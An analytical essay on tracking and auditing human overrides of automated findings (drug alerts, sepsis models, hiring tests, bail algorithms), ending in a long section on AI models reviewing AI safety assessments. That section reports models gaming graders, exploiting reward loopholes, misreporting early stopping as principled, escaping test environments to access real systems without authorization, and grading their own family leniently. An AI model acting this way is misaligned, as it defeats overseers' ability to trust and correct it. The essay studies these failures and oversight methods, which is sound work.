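Later developers can learn from a comment beside disputed code why somebody dismissed a finding. To learn whether the dismissal was right, an organization has to record its overrides and find out what happened afterwards. Hospitals have studied doctors' overrides of drug warnings for more than 20 years, and their experience shows that such records can easily mislead.

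### What to record

| What to record | Example from a drug warning |
|---|---|
| The finding, with the software's version and threshold | Kidney function is too low for this drug |
| The expert's own judgment before seeing the finding | Standard dose |
| The expert's reason for the override | The low reading is a temporary dip |
| The information available at the time | Test results and drug list when the doctor decided |
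| What the expert did | Kept the dose and ordered a new blood test |
| The outcome | The new test result and any harm to the patient |

An auditor who knows that the patient's kidneys later failed will find it hard to judge the earlier decision fairly without a copy of the information available at the time. The organization also needs the same record for findings the expert accepted, because it can learn little from her overrides unless it knows how often she accepts wrong findings.

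The reason recorded for an override should be something another person can check. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists the reasons doctors gave in 23 studies. Two of the most common were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. When a doctor promises to monitor the patient, the record has to include whether the monitoring took place. When the patient has tolerated the drug before, the hospital can enter that in the software, which should then stop raising the same alert. Some doctors chose "other" and left the explanation blank, so nobody could check their reasons.

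Even counting overrides takes care. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes doctors who changed an order after an alert and later entered the original order again. The researchers counted this as an override if the doctor re-entered the identical prescription within 48 hours. A hospital that looks only at the first response would record these doctors as accepting the alert.

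### Medication alerts

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts on average. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors in Saudi Arabia overrode only 22% to 29% of alerts, depending on whether they were treating emergency patients, inpatients or outpatients.

The fact that doctors ignore nine alerts in ten is not enough to establish that the doctors are careless or that the alerts are worthless. Many of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors compare overrides with patients' charts and published guidelines. These auditors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the kind of alert. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. The last column of the table multiplies the override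 rate by the share of overrides that the auditors did not consider appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but the auditors thought nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes another audit of kidney alerts, in which doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts and only 85 of the 289 overrides that the researchers examined were appropriate.

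The auditors' verdicts are still opinions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts from the same three years as the Nanji study, with almost the same override rate, but judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the Nanji study. Within each study, auditors usually agreed closely. The two studies used different samples, but a gap this wide suggests that their auditors also applied different standards.

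The audit behind the 68.2% figure took eight random overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, so that figure applies to heavy overriders, not doctors in general. Among the 158 inappropriate overrides, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% at risk of a dangerous excess of serotonin, and 16.5% at risk of heart damage.

Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues checked whether patients came to harm, and all five reported more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides. Very sick patients take more drugs and suffer more complications anyway, which may explain some of the difference.

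### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alerts stop reacting to them, which hospital staff call *alert fatigue*. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said that false alarms had made them lose trust in the system's warnings, and that they overrode most alerts, whether or not the alerts were appropriate. Among the people who governed the alerts, leaders responsible for safety feared most that an alert would fail to appear when it should. This is understandable, since they may be blamed for a missing alert, while extra alerts mostly waste other people's time.

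The timing of alerts is a cause, as well as their number. Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained of alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. Some alerts also go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's medications that was meant for hospital admissions but also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the record. Outpatient providers' overrides of that alert therefore can't be used to assess their judgment.

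A high override rate can also reflect a consistent reason. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of the alerts overall, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had a previous record of such painkillers and, by subtraction, only 37 of the other 949 alerts, or 4%. They were evidently reading the alerts and treating earlier use as a reason to continue, though these figures can't show whether it was a good reason.

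*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists proposed remedies, including ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for overriding the severe ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber responds. The last idea is risky because software that learned only from override rates would treat the allergy and kidney alerts in the Nanji study alike, and would hide the warnings doctors most needed to see. The software should learn from audited overrides instead.

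### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several external validations, including one published in 2021, found the model poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. The usual measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first model produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83.

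Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, where it scored 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

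So even doctors who judged every flagged patient perfectly would dismiss 74% to 87% of them. An administrator who set a target of 50% acceptance, for example, would be asking for unnecessary treatment. The software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the burden is heavier if every alert counts separately. Staff would then have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

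Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had organ failure and a doctor had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. This is a common research definition, but it makes the doctor's decision part of the ground truth. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Doctors treat 15 of the 20 and dismiss the other 85 alerts, including five real cases. If those five never receive antibiotics, the data will contain 15 correct alerts and 85 false alarms, and every override will appear correct.

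The opposite error is also possible, since an alert might prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that then make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model came into use, which is some reassurance, though it doesn't account for sepsis that nobody treated.

### Misses that nobody counts

Almost any record of overrides has the same problem. When an expert accepts a finding, somebody acts on it and usually discovers whether it was right. When she dismisses one, often nobody investigates further, and a mistaken dismissal is discovered only if the issue later causes visible damage.

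In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the expert accepted 37.5 findings, of which 9.5 were false alarms, and dismissed 97.5, of which 12 were real problems. The organization will probably learn about all 9.5 false alarms she accepted. If only two of the 12 real problems surface, her overrides will appear to be right 98% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. Even if everyone reports honestly, a record like this will make the expert look better and the software look worse every year.

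Economists have found ways around this in a few workplaces.

### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The companies cared a lot about how long workers stayed, because the typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

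After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, then divided the total by the most exceptions possible with those applicants. Without that division, a manager with few highly rated applicants to choose from would have seemed too ready to override the ratings. The average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location.

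That comparison could mislead if some managers had weaker green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore measured how long applicants stayed when managers first passed them over and then hired them in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be chance. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red.

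The researchers also checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. They had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions improved it. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, but this doesn't fully remove the weakness. A company could avoid it by recording its offers.

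The managers in this research rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. A surgeon choosing a colleague may not do as badly.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to score overrides even when half of the possible outcomes never occur. It examines 37,855 pretrial release decisions by 62 judges in a large American city. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm estimated this risk and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

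A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether a judge was right to detain him. The court's shift system assigned judges more or less by chance, so judges working comparable shifts received similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have gotten into trouble if the judges had released everyone. They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

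They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would do exactly as well as it did, so any difference in results would come from better or worse predictions. This separates disputes about facts from disputes about thresholds, which a simple count of overrides mixes together.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points. The results depend on the trend continuing up to 100%, but they barely changed when the researchers estimated the trend in several other ways or counted only arrests for violent crimes.

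The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. Judges' years of experience did not predict their performance, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

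These judges are the best evidence so far that some people can improve on a machine by overruling it. But anyone who assumes they belong to that group may be wrong, since most of the judges' colleagues presumably thought their own overrides were sensible too.

Other organizations could use the same method. If a hospital assigned disputed scans to radiologists at random, it could use the results from those who followed up nearly every finding to estimate how many of the findings dismissed by their stricter colleagues were real. This would require many cases and radiologists who varied widely in how often they dismissed findings.

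### Inspectors who skipped the algorithm's restaurants

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a trial in which a large American city tried to send its health inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city then combined their choices with those of two algorithms and gave each inspector a list in random order. One algorithm just averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

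Each violation earned a restaurant one, two or five points, depending on how serious it was. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those chosen by either algorithm averaged about five points more, and the simple algorithm did about as well as the complicated one. But the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there.

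When the city asked why, the most common answer was that the algorithms ignored travel distance. The researchers could check this reason by comparing distances, and they found that inspectors had often passed up a closer restaurant on the algorithms' list. They also found little sign that inspectors chose more overdue restaurants or more serious violations. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) give the inspectors slightly more credit, concluding that they overrode the algorithms partly to serve the department's other goals, but without improving outcomes.

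Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the rest were. If inspectors recognized the clean ones and skipped them, the algorithms' advantage would be smaller than it looks. The city could have found out by inspecting a random sample of the skipped restaurants.

### Following up a sample of dismissed findings

A random sample is the simplest remedy for most organizations. Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 findings in a year. The organization picks 100 at random, has someone other than the original expert investigate them thoroughly, and finds four real problems. The best estimate is that 4% of the dismissed findings, or 40, were real.

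The estimate is very uncertain. The textbook formula for the standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.02

An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 9.9%, or 11 to 99 real problems among the 1,000. Adding and subtracting two standard errors works poorly when the count is so small. Here it gives a range from 0% to 8%, but 0% is impossible because the sample contains four real problems.

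Whether that is precise enough depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. The earlier break-even point of about 5%, for a miss 20 times as harmful, is inside the interval, so the organization can't yet tell whether its experts are dismissing too much. If a miss is only five times as harmful, the break-even point is about 17%, and the dismissals were clearly justified as a group. If it is 200 times as harmful, the break-even point is 0.5%, and the experts should have acted on everything they dismissed. In the last two cases, a larger sample would waste money.

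In the uncertain case, following up 400 findings and discovering 16 real problems would narrow the range to roughly 23 to 64 in 1,000, which still includes the break-even point. Finding no real problems in a sample of 100 would not prove that the experts were always right, because, as a rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the sample size, here 30 in 1,000.

An organization can investigate a larger share of the severe findings than of the minor ones, provided it weights the results to correct for this. Suppose 100 of the dismissed findings were severe and 900 were minor, and it follows up 50 of each. It finds three real problems among the severe findings and one among the minor ones. Each severe problem counts as two because the organization checked half of the severe findings, and each minor problem counts as 18 because it checked one in 18 of the minor findings.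 The estimate is 3 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 24 real problems. Without weighting, applying the rate of four in 100 to all 1,000 dismissed findings would give 40.

The follow-up has to be able to detect the problem. A software company can have an engineer spend a day on a dismissed bug, but a doctor can't ethically biopsy a random sample of women whose scans look normal. Breast screening programs have to wait and see who develops cancer, as the British researchers did. Waiting takes few resources, but the software may have changed by the time the results are known.

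### Changing who decides

An organization that has this information should use it to change who has the final say, starting with differences between types of case. The hospitals in the Nanji study could have stopped interrupting doctors with allergy alerts about drugs the patient had safely taken before. For kidney alerts, they could have required a pharmacist to agree before an override took effect. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a system upgrade intended to prevent overrides of alerts about the most dangerous allergies. A rule this strict needs an emergency exception, because a patient sometimes needs a drug that the software blocks.

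Adjusting each expert's authority to make the final decision is harder. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of managers who make many exceptions, and in their data those managers did make worse hires. Among the bail judges, however, those who often overrode the algorithm performed no worse than those who seldom did. An organization should therefore look at how an expert's overrides turned out rather than how many there were. Seniority can't replace this check, because experience didn't predict the judges' performance.

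Individual records are usually thin. Suppose follow-up finds three real problems among 50 of one expert's dismissals and one among 50 of another's. The first expert's rate is 6% and the second's is 2%, but a difference of two cases could easily be luck. A standard correction is to pull each person's rate toward the average for the group:

adjusted rate = (*r* + *k* × *g*) / (*n* + *k*)

*r* is the number of real problems found among the *n* dismissals followed up, *g* is the group's average rate, and *k* is how many cases the average should count for. The more alike the experts really are, the larger *k* should be. With a group average of 4% and *k* set at 100, the two rates become 4.7% and 3.3%, a gap that gives little reason to treat these experts differently.

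With more data, real differences between experts emerge. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably grade individual judges, but judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second. Judges predicted from the first half to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the second. An organization could reasonably let experts with a long record of good overrides decide alone, and ask everyone else to get a second opinion before dismissing a serious finding.

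Experts who know their decisions are being scored may also change their behavior for the wrong reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detention. They returned to normal soon after the vote, and the change had little effect on misconduct. If a hospital punished doctors only for bad overrides, it would encourage them to accept false alarms, as the fear of lawsuits does. Its record should therefore count wrong acceptances as mistakes too.

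Neither the experts nor the software should have the final decision permanently, because the software changes. When it flagged a patient, Epic's second sepsis model was correct about twice as often as the first, so a doctor's good record of dismissing the old alerts does little to justify dismissing the new ones. If the organization gives the final decision to the software, it should still have experts record their own judgments in a random sample of cases before they see the software's answer. Otherwise it won't be able to tell if the experts have become the better judges again.

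## Acting on safety findings produced by AI

A hospital that follows up on cases where its doctors overrode an automated reviewer can eventually find out which patients had sepsis or cancer. AI developers now use AI models to look for safety problems in other AI models, but they may never learn whether a finding they dismissed was right. The fullest public record of this work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. With each major release, it publishes a *system card*, a long report on the new model's abilities and risks.

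### What the models review

AI reviewers are mostly used to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, because there are far too many for people to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. An older model, Opus 4.7, summarized them and scored each summary for surprising or concerning behavior, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from what the task asked for.

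Developers also screen live conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses after each of its responses whether the conversation involves a harmful request. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would flag 780 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones out of a million. Even so, since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods did not identify.

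In a behavioral audit, one model typically plays the users and tools in invented situations that might lead the model under test to misbehave, and another model scores the result. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity also reviewed each audit transcript, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts got a high score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no information about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The audit would make the model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but less safe if the model takes more liberties because nothing seems real. The AI judge's score is a good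 reason to run an experiment that would show which is happening. Anthropic had already run such an experiment on Opus 4.8, suppressing the internal signs of test awareness, and found moderate effects.

### Claude's review of the Opus 4.8 assessment

Models now critique the written assessment too. Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card on May 28, 2026, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the chapter on *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos Preview could also direct other AI agents and search many of the company's internal Slack channels, which held the vast majority of the discussion about the chapter.

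Anthropic asked Claude to compare the draft with the internal discussions and report any material misrepresentation, omitted concern or other important shortcoming, but not typos or minor mistakes. It also told Claude not to disclose commercially sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims that Anthropic could not support. The result was to be a short opinion fit for publication. Anthropic added a note telling Claude not to read about earlier reviews of this kind, because without the note, Claude had found its own review of the previous card and written a very similar one.

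Anthropic published Mythos Preview's review, which called the draft broadly accurate and candid and found no false statements or evidence of bad-faith omission, but raised three objections. The most important was that the draft concluded the model's habit of speculating about graders had not affected its outward behavior, although no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, in which a model does whatever it expects training to reward instead of what the task is meant to achieve. The second was that the draft needed a clearer account of a pattern that staff had discussed a good deal. The model sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, while evidence from its internals suggested some awareness that it was taking a shortcut. Finally, the review recommended checking that a claim about late-training transcripts held for the version Anthropic was releasing.

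Anthropic replied that the review was broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It did not reply to the other two objections. The card's summary of findings still says that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behavior. The missing test is first mentioned two pages later, in the review.

The final decision on how a new model changes Anthropic's risk assessment belongs to a person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The review was an experimental extra check with no power to delay anything. Anthropic went ahead because it did not expect the trend to cause significant new problems in Opus 4.8. That may well have been right, but the missing evaluation would have tested this kind of forecast.

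### Sharper disagreement in later reviews

Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, contains a review by Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review took 24 minutes, and Mythos 5 began it by pointing out that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Mythos 5 then reviewed the alignment chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

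| Document | Objections in Claude's review | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 card, May | No test for training-gaming; one pattern poorly explained; one claim to confirm | Broadly reasonable; better measurements would be ideal |
| Risk Report, August | One section too reassuring; repeated failures to keep evaluations out of training data; an important incident fully redacted | Fair; with more time, worth addressing the first two in more detail |
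| Mythos 5.1 card, September | Two incidents covered only in aggregate; one borderline result left out; some known blind spots unlisted | Agrees with the broad conclusions, but defends each choice |

The August criticisms were the sharpest. Mythos 5's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of the redacted incident, which the review ranked among the most informative about the models' alignment. Outsiders can't judge that dispute without seeing the incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms and published anyway. Reviewing a near-final draft makes this outcome likely, because the authors have little time left to run an experiment or rewrite a chapter.

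In September Anthropic responded that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two incidents, and that neither was as concerning as one it had reported. It had left out the borderline result because the difference could have been due to chance, as the review acknowledged. These answers are reasonable, but the reply about blind spots is weaker. Anthropic said the main internal discussion concerned behaviors too rare to measure well with any feasible number of tests. It considers this an inherent limit of such testing, but a reader deciding how far to trust the audit would still want it listed.

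It is hard to find a change that one of these objections clearly caused. The September card reports that by the end of training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader nobody had told it about around 5% of the time in alignment-related training tasks. But a model can mention a grader without gaming it, and Anthropic thinks most of these mentions were of this kind. In November, Mythos 5.2's card came closer to filling the gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the card's new "goal-guarding evaluation", which tests whether a model protects its goals from being changed by training. Anthropic built this test after an episode in which Mythos 5.2 seemed to consider how its answer would affect its later training, so the May objection might have had little influence on it.

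### Screening the contractor chats

The August report also disclosed a failure that left an AI reviewer with a lot to read. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have let anyone find suspicious conversations later.

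The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the people had typed, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers to find weaknesses. Staff sorted the flagged transcripts by source before reading any. The middle row of the table was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

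| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | Reading by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends.

If a flag is correct only when it identifies a real attempt to misuse the model, none of the 62 was clearly correct. But many were not mistakes in the ordinary sense, since red-teamers type dangerous requests deliberately and Sonnet 5 was supposed to recognize them. Reading all 62 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes about 16 hours, which is very little time when the possible harm is a biological weapon.

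The sorting is easier to criticize than the flags. According to the Risk Report, a malicious person could probably have gotten hired by one of the vendors that supplied the contractors, and a red-teaming job would have been enough. So a red-teaming label doesn't make a transcript harmless. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, the full 378 could still include about 35 harmful ones, at 95% confidence. Anthropic should probably have read the other 348, which would have taken around 87 hours.

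The sample can't be used to estimate how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, because all 30 transcripts were ones it had flagged. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations works for most organizations, but it would not help much here because real attempts are so rare. If 10 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous, a random 10,000 would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them. Anthropic could run a better test by identifying the red-teaming exercises that sought dangerous biological information and calculating what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. This would probably overestimate how many real attempts it catches, because real attackers may phrase their requests more carefully than red-teamers. Sonnet 5 also read only what the people wrote, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous answer.

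Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

### Incidents that internal checks missed

A second search did find something that had been missed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

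That search used AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search left out a set that should have been included. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

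Reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person almost 400 years of full-time work, so only an AI reviewer could search on this scale. Finding all four known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because a method that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff already knew what these four looked like when they designed the wider search. The first search failed because nobody had included the right transcripts, so a more accurate reviewer would not have helped. People noticed the mistake because they were preparing to show their records to outsiders.

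Outsiders also found problems directly. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that external evaluators, not its own alignment evaluations, had caught the recent incidents.

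### METR's outside reviews

METR's work provides a comparison with human experts who don't work for the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. The reviewers, who had some of Anthropic's non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. They kept that judgment in an updated version of the review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

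None of Claude's published reviews reached such a harsh verdict. This may be partly because Anthropic asked Claude whether its text matched what people inside the company believed, while METR asked whether the evidence justified the conclusion. A report can accurately convey that staff consider a risk very low and still give outsiders too little reason to agree. A developer that wants serious criticism from an AI reviewer should also ask it METR's question.

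METR had found the argument weak, but had not found that the risk was high. Anthropic's August report revised the threshold for this kind of risk and made the case again. METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

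The two sides now agree more about the danger, but still disagree about whether it should have triggered a warning. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of speed, this estimate couldn't show whether the company had crossed it, so somebody would have to decide which way to lean when the evidence is unclear. The company whose release depends on the answer should not make that decision alone.

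The terms of these reviews matter as much as their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers would never see a review that the company had suppressed. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted text. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic let METR and an internal team read the redacted passages and comment on whether each redaction was appropriate. Combining the November and pilot arrangements would be better than using either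 alone.

### What carries over from medicine and code

Some safety findings are as easy to check as a reported crash. If a reviewer says no evaluation tests for training-gaming, anyone with the list of evaluations can check that in an hour. The same goes for a misquoted number or an incident missing from a report. As in code review, seniority should not decide disagreements about such findings, because somebody can look up the answer.

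Other findings can't be settled by a test like a biopsy. If a reviewer suspects that a model would behave badly in an untested situation, waiting for that situation to arise is a poor way to find out. Developers can create some ground truth by training a model with a known hidden flaw and seeing whether the reviewer detects it. A reviewer that misses planted flaws deserves little trust, but one that finds them might still miss accidental flaws of a kind nobody thought to plant.

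An all-clear from an older AI reviewer may also be weak evidence about a new model, because the new model may do things that no earlier model could. Anthropic had used older models to check the computer tasks it trains new models on. They missed loopholes that more capable models later exploited, and staff first noticed the problem through manual review. An audit then found that around half of these tasks rewarded cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training. Giving the older models more computing time and better instructions helped them find more of the loopholes.

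The reviewing model and the model under review often belong to the same family, as they did in every review by Claude described here. Models with similar training may share blind spots, so a second one may add little, as when an expert and software miss the same cases. A model may also favor its own family. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, and that it was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution against favoritism, but it doesn't address shared blind spots. To catch what those miss, a developer could have another company's model review part of the evidence. Few developers would want to give a competitor's model their internal discussions, but an outside organization such as METR could run that model on material that both sides approve.

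The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer. It chooses the reviewer, writes the instructions, can run the review again, and decides what to publish. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing criticism it could have kept private, but readers can't tell how many drafts or runs came before the published version. A developer could largely resolve this doubt by fixing the instructions in advance, logging every run, and giving the log to an outside reviewer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by mid-August.

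Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A later mammogram may still catch a missed cancer in time to treat it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, or reverse an attack. When a miss would do enormous, permanent damage, the break-even probability for acting is tiny, so even a finding that is very probably wrong is worth investigating.

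### Letting a finding start an inquiry

An AI finding should therefore be enough to start an inquiry and to pause a step that would be hard to undo, but people should check the evidence and then decide what to do. Investigating a false alarm takes only some staff time and perhaps causes a short delay. A fixed procedure also helps if a company has already given customers a release date for a model, because an employee with doubts may hesitate to be the one who delays it.

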